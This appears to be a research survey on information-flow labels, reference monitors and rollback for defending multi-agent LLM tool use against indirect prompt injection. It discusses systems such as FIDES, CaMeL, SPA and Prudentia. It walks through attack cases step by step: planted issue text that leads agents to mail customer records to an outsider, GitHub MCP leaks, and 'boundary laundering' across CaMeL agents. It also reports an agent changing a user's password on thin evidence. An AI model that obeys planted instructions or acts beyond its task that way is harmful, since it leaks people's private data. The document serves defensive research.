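# Information-flow control and transactional rollback in multi-agent LLM tool use

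## The problem and the concepts behind it

Information-flow control is a family of security techniques that label each piece of data with where it came from and who may see it, and use the label to restrict where the data can go. In transactional rollback, a technique from databases, a system groups several operations and either accepts all of their effects or discards them all. Both ideas are decades old, and researchers now apply them to agents, which are programs that run a large language model (LLM) in a loop. The model reads text, outputs a request to run a function (a tool call), and receives the result. A tool call may read a file, query a database or send a message. Both techniques are harder to apply when several agents share a task, because each agent acts on text passed along by another.

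### A failure among three agents

Suppose a software company runs three agents for its support staff. The tracker agent reads the public issue tracker, where anyone can report a fault. The database agent can read customer records and add notes to them. The mail agent sends e-mail. A support manager asks the system to read the new issues, look up the affected customers, mark their records as notified and e-mail each customer a status update.

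An attacker wrote one of the new issues. It describes a plausible fault, but a sentence in the middle states that the contact details of all affected customers are routinely sent to an outside address. The tracker agent includes this sentence in its summary. The database agent treats it as another agent's request for the customers' details, runs the query and marks the records. The mail agent receives the list, the address and a reason, and sends the message.

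Each call looks acceptable on its own. Anyone may read a public issue. The database agent is meant to look up customers, and the manager who started the task may see their records. The mail agent must be able to write to outside addresses to reach customers. Together, however, the calls sent private records to a stranger by following instructions in the stranger's own text. Checking only whether each agent may use its tool would not catch this. Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* described the same gap in 1976. Most access controls of the time governed immediate access to an object but ignored the paths that a set of permissions opens between cooperating processes.

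In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built and attacked a system close to this one. It had a database agent, an agent that sends e-mail, and a central orchestrator agent that splits up the user's request and delegates the parts. The attacker could write into one field of a public table but had no access to the private table, which held employees' social security numbers. Access control worked as designed, and the planted text sat in the public table until a privileged user's harmless question led the database agent to read it. The team ran 3,000 trials on each of five models from 2025, and four leaked at least once. The weakest, gpt-4.1-mini, leaked about once in every four to nine queries, depending on the configuration. o4-mini leaked about once in 500 queries in one configuration and never in the rest, and claude-sonnet-4 withstood every attack that relied on e-mail.

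Newer models may well do better on those numbers. Another of the team's experiments, which seems less likely to become outdated, shows that a careful orchestrator does not help much if other agents remove the signs of an attack before passing text to it. When claude-sonnet-4 orchestrated agents running gpt-4.1-mini, the attack succeeded about once in every 6 to 16 queries. The weaker model had paraphrased the planted instruction, so the stronger one never received the wording it would have treated as suspicious.

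Two security companies have shown the public-issue route on a real service. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an agent connected to the code-hosting site GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to tools. When the user asked it to look at the open issues in a public repository, the agent copied private data into a public pull request, even though the tools themselves were sound. A year later Levi, in *GitLost*, reported a similar result against GitHub's own agent feature, which posted the contents of a private repository as a public comment. Both companies sell defences against this kind of attack and staged it on their own repositories, so the demonstrations show that the route exists but not how often attackers use it.

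### The agent loop and indirect prompt injection

The program around the model keeps a list of messages, starting with the developer's standing instructions and the user's task (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). It sends the whole list to the model, together with descriptions of the available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the result to the list and queries the model again. The text the model can see at any moment is the agent's context.

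In this loop, the model only requests a call and ordinary code carries it out, so other code can refuse the call before it runs. Text also stays in the list once it has arrived. *AgentSys* (2026) concludes that an agent processes a planted instruction again at every later decision, so an attacker who fails at step three may still succeed at step nine.

Indirect prompt injection is the planting of instructions in content that an agent will read while working for someone else. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes this as a failure of authority, in which the text influences the agent although its source has no right to direct it. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) traces the failure to the context, which mixes instructions and data without an enforced boundary, whereas conventional software keeps code and data apart. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis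 of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "cross-agent injection" for cases where one compromised agent passes the instruction to others in its messages. The customer leak is an example, since the database agent never reads the issue itself.

Developers wrap each message in tags that mark it as the user's words, a tool's output or the model's own reasoning, and they train the model to give tool output no authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether these tags determine how the model internally represents a message's role. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then ran it on a real conversation and found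 that writing style overrode the tags. Passages written in the style of the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct tags, and still scored 85% when the researchers tagged the whole conversation as user input.

An activation reading is indirect evidence, and in the same paper plain planted commands mostly failed, with success rates of 0 to 2% on all but one model. But the reading predicted whether attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out secrets, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. These models often resist such attacks, which usefully reduces risk, but their resistance depends on cues that the attacker chooses, so it is a poor basis for a guarantee.

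Detecting every planted instruction would not solve the problem. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, point out that a value supplied by an attacker can do harm without any instruction, as when an invoice carries the attacker's account number and the agent pays it exactly as the user asked. In the support example, the attacker could put a false contact address in the issue and rely on the manager's own request to get it used. The model would then need to know where the address came from, which it cannot learn from the sentence itself, however carefully it reads.

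### Labels and how they combine

Invariant Labs proposed preventing leaks like the one in the GitHub case by limiting an agent to one repository per session. This rule would have stopped the leak, but it would also block any legitimate task that needs two repositories. Security labels allow a finer rule because they stay attached to the data as it moves.

The theory comes from Denning, whose model has a set of security classes, a relation → that specifies which classes information may flow between and in which direction, and an operator ⊕ that gives the class of anything computed from two inputs. If a program computes a value from objects a₁ to aₙ and stores it in b, then a₁ ⊕ … ⊕ aₙ → b must hold, where each letter stands for the class of that object. She argued that the need for consistency almost determines how the classes are structured. If data may flow from A to B and from B to C, forbidding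 a flow from A to C is pointless, because the data can go through B. The combined class must also be at least as restrictive as the class of each input. Otherwise a system could forbid copying a into c but allow c := a + b, and a programmer could copy a by setting b to zero. A finite ordering with these properties, in which any two classes have a least restrictive class above both, is a lattice.

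From here on a label is a pair (R, t), where R is the set of people or services that may read the data and t is the level of trust in its source. Two levels, trusted and untrusted, suffice for most purposes, with untrusted the lower. The first half protects confidentiality and the second integrity, which Girrens and Wang trace to the classical models of Bell and LaPadula and of Biba. Data may flow from one label to another that is at least as restrictive:

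(R₁, t₁) ⊑ (R₂, t₂) exactly when R₂ ⊆ R₁ and t₂ ≤ t₁

Data made from two inputs gets the readers common to both and the lower trust:

(R₁, t₁) ⊔ (R₂, t₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂))

Suppose two customers, Dana and Emil, may each see their own record. Dana's record has the label ({support, billing, Dana}, trusted) and Emil's has ({support, billing, Emil}, trusted). A list that contains both records has the label ({support, billing}, trusted), since neither customer may read the other's details. The public issue has the label (everyone, untrusted), so adding it to the list changes the list's label to ({support, billing}, untrusted). The message to the attacker's address has this last label, and it fails both checks because the recipient is not among the permitted readers and untrusted text influenced the message.

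Suppose the agents draft an honest update to Dana from her own record and the issue. Its label is ({support, billing, Dana}, untrusted). Dana may read it, but a strict integrity rule would still block it because it is untrusted.

An agent's context needs a label too. Denning distinguished objects with a fixed class from objects whose class changes with their contents. An outside mailbox has a fixed class, while a context's label becomes more restrictive with each new source the agent reads. This acquired restriction is called taint. Information can also move without being copied, which Denning called implicit flow. If the mail agent writes to a supplier only when Dana's account is overdue, the supplier learns something about Dana from the message's arrival.

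### Exceptions, and the component that enforces the rules

Combining labels can only make them more restrictive, so a system that did nothing else would eventually be unable to do useful work. Two authorised exceptions relax them. Declassification lets more recipients read some data. For example, the head of support may decide that customers can learn how many accounts the fault affected, although the count derives from everybody's records. Endorsement treats untrusted data as trusted, as when a support worker confirms that an address given in the issue belongs to Dana. Each exception changes only its own part of the label, either the set of readers or the trust level, so confirming Dana's address gives her no right to Emil's record.

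Researchers disagree about how much care an exception needs. Costa and colleagues allow a policy to accept an untrusted answer once its format limits it to a choice such as yes or no, reasoning that a single bit leaves the attacker little room. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, object that one bit can be enough to cause harm if it decides whether a confidential draft may leave the organisation. The objection looks right insofar as the size of an answer measures how much an attacker can write, not what depends on the answer. For the same reason, untrusted text should not influence a decision to declassify. Otherwise, an attacker could use the planted issue to request the exception the attack needs.

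A reference monitor is a component outside the model that checks every action before it takes effect. Security engineers traditionally require that no action can bypass it, that nobody can tamper with it, and that it is small enough to verify. In an agent, it sits between the request for a tool call and its execution, where it compares the call's labels with a policy. The monitor and the code that assigns the labels both belong to the trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Preventing bypass is hard with agents because, as Zhou and Zhang note, one action may set off effects across tools, delegated agents and outside services, and some of these effects may never reach the monitor.

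### Transactions and the three kinds of effect

An effect is a change that a tool call makes outside the agent's own context. A transaction is a group of operations whose effects the system either accepts together (a commit) or discards together (an abort). If the database agent marks forty records as notified and the process crashes after the twenty-fifth, a database that treats the batch as one transaction ends up with all forty marks or none. Databases usually do this with a write-ahead log, a file on durable storage where they record each change before making it. After a crash, the database reads the log, completes the transactions that had committed and reverses the rest. Rollback means restoring the state from before a transaction began. Some systems avoid much of this work by staging effects, which means keeping them in a private copy or a queue until commit.

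Rollback requires control over the state being restored, but agents often act on systems that belong to others. In those cases, an agent can use compensation instead, which means taking a new action that offsets the earlier one. In database research, a saga is a series of steps that each have a compensation ready.

Effects are therefore reversible, compensable or irreversible. The marks in the customer records are reversible because the database still has the old values. A technician's visit booked with an outside firm is compensable because the company can cancel it, perhaps for a fee, though the firm will still know that somebody booked. A delivered e-mail is irreversible. An effect can change from one kind to another over time. The e-mail is reversible while it waits in the company's own outgoing queue, and a mark in a record is no longer cleanly reversible once a colleague has read it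 and told the customer that an update is on the way.

Zhou and Zhang observe that the classical machinery relies on a retry repeating the same operation under the same identifier, which lets a service recognise the duplicate. After a timeout, an agent may instead replan, change the arguments or pick another tool, even though the first attempt may have succeeded.

### Why the two techniques belong together

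When the mail agent tries to send the list, a monitor that checks labels blocks the call, so the customers' details don't leak. But the database agent has already marked the records as notified, and blocking the call doesn't undo that. The support staff are left with records that wrongly show the customers received an update. Rollback would clear those marks, but if the message had already gone out, it wouldn't get the list back from the attacker.

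Such refusals are common. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted attacks, Girrens and Wang's label checks reduced attack success to zero, but they also cut the share of tasks completed when no attack was present from 53% to 29%, mainly because so many legitimate tasks depend on outside data. Their system checks a complete plan before any tool runs, so a refused plan leaves no effects to undo. An agent that decides step by step has no complete plan to check, so a refusal can come after some of its actions have taken effect. Staging can hold those effects back, but a person or program must then decide whether to release them. A queue of pending e-mails shows whose text influenced each one only if the labels are still attached.

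## How labels decide whether a tool call may run

Suppose one agent now does the work of all three agents in the support example. It can read the public tracker, look up and edit customer records, and send e-mail. A monitor keeps a label for the agent's context. The label starts at (everyone, trusted) because the context at first holds only the developer's instructions and the manager's request.

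The agent reads the new issues, which the tool returns with the label (everyone, untrusted). The monitor combines this label with the context's, which becomes (everyone, untrusted). The model then requests Dana's and Emil's records. Each tool has a policy that sets which labels a call may have, and the policy for lookups is lenient because a lookup doesn't change anything or send data out. A tool that reads and sends in a single call would need a stricter check before it starts. When the records arrive, the context's label becomes ({support, billing}, untrusted). The model follows the planted sentence and requests an e-mail to the attacker's address. The monitor checks the labels of the context and the call's arguments against the e-mail policy. The recipient is not a permitted reader and the context is untrusted, so the e-mail tool does not run.

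The monitor applied the policy to the labels without checking the issue's text for instructions, so the text could not change the decision, however persuasive it was. An honest issue would have produced the same labels and therefore the same decision. The agent can no longer write to Dana either, because its context also contains Emil's record, which she may not read.

### The planner model behind FIDES

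Costa and colleagues built such checks into FIDES, a Microsoft research system from 2025, and described the agent formally to prove what the checks guarantee. They split the agent into a planner and a loop. The planner is a function that takes the latest message and its saved state, and returns a new state and one of three actions: query the model, call a tool, or finish with an answer. The loop carries out the action and passes the resulting message back to the planner. The checks are part of the loop, so they apply whichever planner a developer uses.

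When the loop queries the model, the reply gets the combined label of everything in the query. When the planner asks for a call to a tool f with arguments a₁ to aₙ, the loop applies the tool's policy first. If the call passes, the tool runs and its result gets the label

ℓ(result) = ℓ(f) ⊔ ℓ(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(aₙ) ⊔ ℓ(data f may read)

where ℓ(f) is the label of the decision to call the tool. Any stored data that the tool may write gets this label too. So if a lenient policy let the agent edit Dana's record after reading the issue, the record itself would become untrusted, and the next agent to read it would inherit the restriction.

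FIDES has two basic policies. The trusted-action policy permits a consequential call only if both the decision to make it and its arguments have trusted labels. The permitted-flow policy lets data leave only if every recipient is one of the data's permitted readers. Permitted flow alone does not stop an injection. An attacker could still trigger a message, but not one that discloses data to someone who isn't permitted to read it.

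For tools that send data, the team mostly accepted a call that met either policy. If the manager asks the agent to send a record to an outside auditor, and no untrusted text has influenced the agent, the system can treat the disclosure as intended. The rule also allows the honest update to Dana, because she is a permitted reader of everything the agent has read if it has read only her record and the issue, even though its context is untrusted. Sending the list to the attacker fails both policies.

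Costa and colleagues proved that the loop can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. If the exact steps an agent performed are replayed on two data stores that differ only in their secret data, the public data must come out the same both times, which means that no step copied a secret into a public place. The property does not cover what an observer learns from the choice of steps, as when the supplier infers from a message's arrival that Dana's account is overdue. The team accepted this gap because closing it would in effect forbid every call that may write public data after any call that may read secrets.

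How much the gap matters is disputed. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a small programming language for agents and proves a stronger property for it. The paper argues that ignoring control flow protects least where data and control are interchangeable, because control flow can then leak information efficiently. Agents fit that description well, since the text they read determines what they do next. The stronger property is only probabilistic, because models are, and it does not cover what an observer learns from whether a program finishes.

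### Hiding values from the model that plans

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed the dual-model pattern, which keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tools. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a privileged model with access to tools and a quarantined model that reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The quarantined model's answers go into variables, which the privileged model can pass to tools by name without seeing their contents.

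When a tool result arrives, the FIDES planner compares each field's label with the context's label. If adding a field would not make the context more restricted, the planner leaves it as ordinary text. It stores any other field in a new variable and shows the model only the variable's name. In the tracker, an issue's number and date might stay visible while its title and body are stored in variables. Just before a call runs, FIDES replaces the variable names with the stored values, which keep their own labels. A trusted decision to call a tool can therefore include an untrusted argument. For example, a policy for sending messages could require a trusted recipient but still allow text from the web in the body.

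If the manager wants a summary of the issues, the planner passes the variable to the quarantined model and gets the summary back in another variable, which keeps the untrusted label. The planner can also read a variable directly, but the context then takes on that variable's label. To make this less restrictive, FIDES can limit the quarantined model's answer to a set format and record the format in the label. FIDES ranks formats by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no answers to fixed lists of options to free text. A policy can then allow an untrusted yes or no where it would block an untrusted sentence.

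Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to read three e-mails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The quarantined model first answers yes or no, and the planner reads that answer. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it. The sender influences the plan by only one bit, but the event will contain whatever details the sender wrote. Zhou and Zhang's objection that one bit is enough when something important depends on it fully applies here.

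### Security and cost on AgentDojo

The team tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which contains 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated environments. They paired every user task with every attacker goal from the same environment and used an attack that assumes the attacker knows the agent's tools. AgentDojo has no security labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. This labeling keeps the experiment clean, but in a real deployment, nobody knows in advance which fields attackers will choose.

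With GPT-4o and no defence, 152 injections succeeded. FIDES with variables but without policy checks let 21 through, about as many as a simple defence in which the model discards the tools it won't need before it starts. With the checks on, no injection succeeded against any of the planners, including the basic one that hides nothing. These counts exclude cases where the team judged that AgentDojo had wrongly recorded a success. The variables were meant to recover some of the usefulness lost to the checks.

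The table gives the percentage of tasks that each planner completed when nobody attacked it. The last column is the unweighted average of the four environments.

| Model and planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84 |
| GPT-4o, basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 42 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50 |
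| o1, basic, no checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84 |
| o1, basic, with checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44 |
| o1, FIDES, with checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 61 |

These 2025 results come from models that are now old, and the gain from GPT-4o to o1 came largely from better use of the variables. Current models would probably do better in the workspace and travel environments, where almost all tasks are possible without reading untrusted text. By the team's classification, an agent can complete about 56% of the banking tasks and 57% of the Slack tasks without making a plan that depends on untrusted text. FIDES with o1 had already reached 56% and 54%. Some of those completions were lucky guesses, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that a better model would gain little in those two environments under the same policies.

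The policies in the experiment were also looser than the formal ones. For consequential tools such as bank transfers, they checked the label of the decision to call the tool but ignored the labels of the arguments. An attacker's account number stored in a variable could therefore end up in a payment that the model had chosen to make in a trusted context. Girrens and Wang warn that planted values like this can do harm without any instruction, and we can learn little about them from the zero in the attack results.

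### Writing the program before reading anything

If untrusted text should not affect the plan, an agent can make the whole plan before any such text arrives. An early system of this kind was f-secure, which *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) introduced. It keeps low-integrity information out of the planning stage but still generates its steps one at a time. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), goes further. Its privileged model turns the user's request into a program, and an interpreter then runs it. For the support manager's request, the program might look like this:

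```
issues = read_issues(status="new")
ids = ask_quarantined("Which customers are affected?", issues)
for id in ids:
    record = get_customer(id)
    mark_notified(id)
    send_email(record.email, "We are working on the fault.")
```

The planted sentence reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot send anything, and no line of the program mails a list to an outside address. The attacker can still influence the value of `ids`, perhaps so that the wrong customers receive the update. CaMeL controls such values by attaching capabilities to them, which, as Girrens and Wang explain, record where a value came from and who may receive it. The interpreter checks these capabilities against the tool's policy at each call. A policy for `mark_notified` could reject customer numbers that derive from a public issue, and one for `send_email` could require that the address come from the customer database.

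Policies of this kind can express rules that comparing two labels cannot. But the guarantee depends on someone writing a correct and complete policy for every tool, whereas a lattice applies the same flow rule everywhere.

A program written in advance cannot solve every task. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if a single sequence of tool calls and a single final answer solve it whatever the data is. Formally, if ⟦t⟧(d) is the set of action sequences that solve task t when the stored data is d, then t is data independent when a single sequence belongs to ⟦t⟧(d) for every possible d. Sending the latest three e-mails to a colleague is data independent if the agent can pass on their text without reading it. Completing whatever is due today on a to-do list is not, because the list determines which tools the agent needs.

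Branches in the program help with choices that the planning model can foresee, such as whether an e-mail asks for a meeting, but not when the data contains the instructions for the task. Several of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which is hard for a monitor to distinguish from an injection. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that CaMeL's plan cannot depend on results that arrive during the run. FIDES at least lets the agent open a variable and accept the resulting restrictions.

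### Why the restrictions pile up

Those restrictions last. If Lₖ is the context's label after k messages and mₖ is the latest message, then

Lₖ = Lₖ₋₁ ⊔ ℓ(mₖ)

so the set of permitted readers can shrink but never grow, and a context that has become untrusted stays untrusted. A support agent that opens one public issue at nine in the morning is still untrusted at five, when it is doing something unrelated. Starting a fresh context clears the label, but the records that the agent edited in the meantime kept theirs, and reading one of them brings the restriction back. Security researchers call this label creep.

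Label creep also occurs in ordinary programs, but there an analyst can see that c := a + b depends only on a and b, whereas a language model has no such line to inspect. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the propagation of labels through models an open problem, since for now a system can only assume that an answer carries the labels of all its inputs. It also raises the question of how finely to divide the context, for example by giving text from each website its own label. Finer labels help until the model reads two pieces together, at which point the pieces share a label again. FIDES keeps pieces apart by storing them in variables.

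### Dropping the inputs that made no difference

An answer often does not need all the text in the context. In *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to identify these cases and give the answer a less restrictive label.

The model first answers a prompt x from the full set of documents C, producing an answer y. The system then considers a less restrictive label L′ and keeps only the documents that L′ allows, a set written C|L′. It accepts L′ if

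U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C|L′) ≤ λ

Here U is the negative of perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, and λ is a tolerance that the developer sets. The original answer must be nearly as likely without the restricted documents as with them. Testing every subset of twenty documents would take more than a million comparisons, so the method searches through labels instead. With only two levels of trust, there is one alternative to test. The search would find every minimal acceptable label if adding documents never made an answer less likely, but sometimes it does, so the search is a heuristic.

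The model then answers again using only the permitted documents, and the user gets this second answer with the label L′. This step provides the security, because an attacker's text cannot appear in an answer that the model wrote without seeing it. That holds for any value of λ, so a badly chosen λ reduces the quality of the answer but not its safety. The attacker can still affect the label, because the test starts from the answer to the full context, but this is a much narrower channel than writing part of the answer.

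On three datasets, the method found exactly the right label in at least 75% of cases and a less restrictive label than the default in at least 50%. In conversations between agents and tools, its label was less restrictive than the one a model predicted when asked directly in more than 85% of cases. The method needs extra passes through the model, and it doesn't help when the user asks about the untrusted text itself. If the manager wants a summary of the new issues, the summary depends on those issues, so its label stays untrusted.

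*GIF* (2026) measures influence more finely. It estimates how much small changes to the numerical representation of an input passage shift the probabilities of the possible outputs. A policy can then set a threshold above which the flow counts. This would help with passages that have only a little influence but can't be left out without spoiling the result. But a passage below the threshold still contributes to the answer, so the choice of threshold does affect security here, and an attacker may need only a small flow into an important decision.

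### Planning with the policies in view

The planners in FIDES and CaMeL have no information about the policies that apply to them. They may open a variable unnecessarily, which can make the policies forbid the one call the task requires. In one of AgentDojo's Slack tasks, FIDES listed all the channels although the user had already named the right one, and the listing alone made the context untrusted.

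Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES to avoid such mistakes. They left the enforcement unchanged but gave the model more information. Each tool's description states its policy, and the model can see the current label of its context. Before opening a variable, the model must call a planning tool, explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it plans to make afterwards.

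Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text when the agent opens it. Suppose an e-mail lists ten chores, each of which needs a consequential call. If the user endorses the e-mail, the agent can do all ten without asking again; otherwise, the user has to approve each call. The team deliberately left out the matching option for confidentiality, because whether a disclosure is acceptable depends too much on the recipient and occasion.

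To measure the benefit, they counted how often an agent needs human approval. For one run, let v be the number of calls that fail the policy check and so require approval. The human load is the sum of v over all the tasks that the agent completes, and TCR@k is the share of tasks that it completes with v no greater than k. They argue that earlier comparisons, including their own group's, were unfair to label checks because they compared a protected agent that got no human help (TCR@0) with an unprotected agent that could take any action without approval. Products such as GitHub Copilot ask the user to approve most actions that change anything, and label checks require fewer approvals than that.

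Label checks substantially reduce the need for approval. With the model o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every consequential call completed 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks without help. Adding basic label checks raised this to 35.5%, while FIDES reached 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 over the whole benchmark) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). On WASP, a benchmark in which an agent browses imitations of GitLab and Reddit, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded, whereas attacks diverted the unprotected agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site. However, WASP is an easy test for any design that hides hostile text, because the agent never has to read that text to complete the user tasks, which are to post a comment or upvote a post.

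In counting approvals, the team assumed that people approve what they should, and their claim that no attack succeeds on AgentDojo assumes that people refuse the rest. Endorsement depends more on people judging correctly than approval does, because someone endorsing an e-mail has to spot the one bad sentence in it, while someone approving calls sees each concrete action. In the support example, the manager might skim the issue and endorse it because it looks like a plausible fault report. The context would then stay trusted, which is enough to allow sending data under the either-or rule, so the list would go to the attacker even though the attacker is not a permitted reader. Requiring outgoing messages to satisfy both policies would prevent this, but it would also block disclosures that the manager wants.

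### Carrying labels from one request to the next

An agent that remembers earlier work can pick up an attack one day and act on it the next. Girrens and Wang designed SPA for such agents. As in CaMeL, the model plans once per request, before any tool runs, but SPA's planning language is much smaller. A plan can load a saved result, call a tool, query a quarantined model, show something to the user, branch, or loop. It cannot do arithmetic or build strings, so every dependency is visible in the plan, and a checker can compute all the labels before execution.

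The checker also covers the information that explicit secrecy leaves out. It carries a label for the current position in the plan, written pc, and gives a step s that uses the values x₁ to xₙ the label

λ(s) = pc ⊔ λ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(xₙ)

At a branch, the checker adds the condition's label to pc for both outcomes because it cannot determine in advance which one will occur. If a plan writes to the supplier only when Dana's account is overdue, the message gets the label of Dana's account data even though its text contains nothing about her. The supplier is not allowed to read that data, so the checker rejects the plan. The checker does not tell the model why or let it try again, so the model cannot keep revising an unsafe plan until it passes.

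SPA saves each result in three parts: the value, its label, and a short description of what it is and which request produced it. On Tuesday, when the user asks the agent to pay yesterday's invoice, the planning model sees only the description, so a sentence hidden in the invoice cannot reach the model. When the plan loads the invoice, the account number still has its untrusted label, and a payment tool that requires trusted arguments rejects it. This blocks the attack that FIDES's experimental policies would have allowed, but it also blocks payment of every legitimate invoice from an outside supplier, because those invoices have the same label and SPA has no way to endorse anything. Girrens and Wang list limited forms of endorsement as future work.

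The memory test split each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into two to five successive requests. Agents using GPT-5.4 nano completed 62.5% of the tasks without label checks and 35.3% with them. When an earlier request had saved a suitable result, later plans loaded it in 95.4% of cases without checks and 89.9% with them, so hiding the values did not prevent their reuse. Attacks succeeded in 0.3% of runs without label checks and 0.2% with them.

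Those attack rates are weak evidence for the labels, because planning in advance had already stopped nearly all the attacks. In the single-request version, only four of 949 attacks succeeded without label checks, so adding the checks improved measured security very little and greatly reduced the number of completed tasks. However, the benchmark's attacks mostly plant instructions, while labels on arguments are meant to stop attackers who plant values. Only 0.6% of attacks succeeded even when Girrens and Wang showed the saved values to the planning model, but they concede that the attack they used is a weak test of delayed injection. Whether SPA's strictness is worth the lost tasks will depend on how common attacks through planted values turn out to be.

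### Harm that passes every check

All these designs assume that data is labeled correctly when it enters the system. Costa and colleagues infer who may read an e-mail from its sender and recipients, although somebody may have shared it more widely. In the support example, a developer could easily make the opposite error by labeling the whole customer database as trusted, forgetting that customers can edit their own contact notes. An instruction planted in such a note would then arrive as trusted text, and every later check would rely on the wrong label, even if the check itself worked correctly. When several agents exchange messages, each message also needs a reliable label.

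A wrong policy has the same effect. Treating lookups as harmless is reasonable for an internal database, but a web search sends its search terms to an outside server. An agent that searches the web for Dana's name and "overdue account" discloses information about Dana through a tool that its developer classified as a lookup. Girrens and Wang therefore include the lattices and the policies of all tools in SPA's trusted computing base. FIDES, CaMeL and Prudentia also trust the tools themselves. SPA has an optional mode that hides the tools' descriptions from the planning model in case one contains an injection. About three quarters of the runs in that mode failed because SPA could not match the plan to the installed tools.

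Some attacks do only what the policy allows. Costa and colleagues did not count some AgentDojo cases of this kind as real injections. In one, an attacker caused the agent to create a calendar event with no participants, which the policy permitted. In another, the agent repeated a planted recommendation in its travel advice to the user. An e-mail can also make the quarantined model return an empty summary. In the support example, the update to Dana could include a false report that the fault is already fixed, and the either-or rule would allow the message because she is a permitted reader.

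The model can also act badly without any attacker. One of AgentDojo's banking tasks asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transaction descriptions because they were untrusted. GPT-4o did not open them, classified one payment as suspicious from its amount alone, and changed the password. Because the descriptions stayed hidden, the context was still trusted and the policy allowed the call. The new password took effect at once.

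## How labels travel between agents and tool servers

FIDES and CaMeL each protect one agent, so a single program can keep all the labels in its own memory. Suppose the company again splits the support work among the tracker, database and mail agents. Each agent has its own context and monitor, and the agents share information by sending messages.

### What a plain-text message loses

After the database agent reads the tracker agent's summary and both customers' records, its context has the label ({support, billing}, untrusted), as before, and so does anything it writes. The database agent then asks the mail agent to send the customers' details to the attacker's address.

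Agents often call one another the way they call tools, through a function that takes a string and returns a string. The called agent treats the string as its user's request. The mail agent's context therefore keeps its starting label, (everyone, trusted), after the message arrives. The trusted-action check passes because the context looks trusted, and the permitted-flow check passes because everyone can apparently read the list. Nobody authorised a declassification or an endorsement, but the message has had the effect of both:

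({support, billing}, untrusted) → (everyone, trusted)

Restrictions can also be lost without an attacker. If an agent summarises a confidential file and passes the summary on as plain text, whatever the summary repeats is no longer restricted.

A label has to travel with each message between agents, and the receiver needs a reason to believe it. Giving every message from another agent the most restrictive label would be safe, but the mail agent could then do almost nothing, because the manager's own request also reaches it through other agents. The sender's monitor can supply the label because it already tracks the context. A label written by the sending model would be unreliable, since the attacker's text could make the model write "trusted". The sender's monitor then becomes part of the receiver's trusted computing base. This is easy enough inside one company, but between companies it means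 relying on another firm's labeling.

Zhou and Zhang describe the same loss where a policy turns into a credential. A user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the policy records both the content and the recipient. The system then issues a credential that only says the agent may send mail. The mail service checks the credential correctly and would deliver to Bob as well. They state the requirement as

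α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

where P is the approved policy, M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it, E gives the effects those checks allow, α translates these effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. An implementation may block more than the policy does, but it must not allow more. Summaries can break this rule too, for example by shortening "approved for release to Alice" to "approved".

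### An attack on three protected agents

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) attacked a system of three agents that each ran CaMeL. An orchestrator delegated work to one agent that could query a database and another that could send e-mail and Slack messages. The user asked the system to send a summary of all job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to e-mail the applicants' data to an outside address.

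The database agent's program fetched the records without showing them to its planner. The orchestrator's program had a quarantined model summarise them, then pasted the summary into a sentence asking the notification agent to send it to Julie. The attack changed neither program. But the notification agent's planner received the whole sentence, including the planted instruction, as its user's request, and wrote a program with an extra line that e-mailed the data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

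The experiment used no tool policies. A policy on the e-mail tool would probably not have helped, because the planner had copied the summary into its own program, where it looked like text from the user. The orchestrator was the last place where the summary was a variable with a recorded origin.

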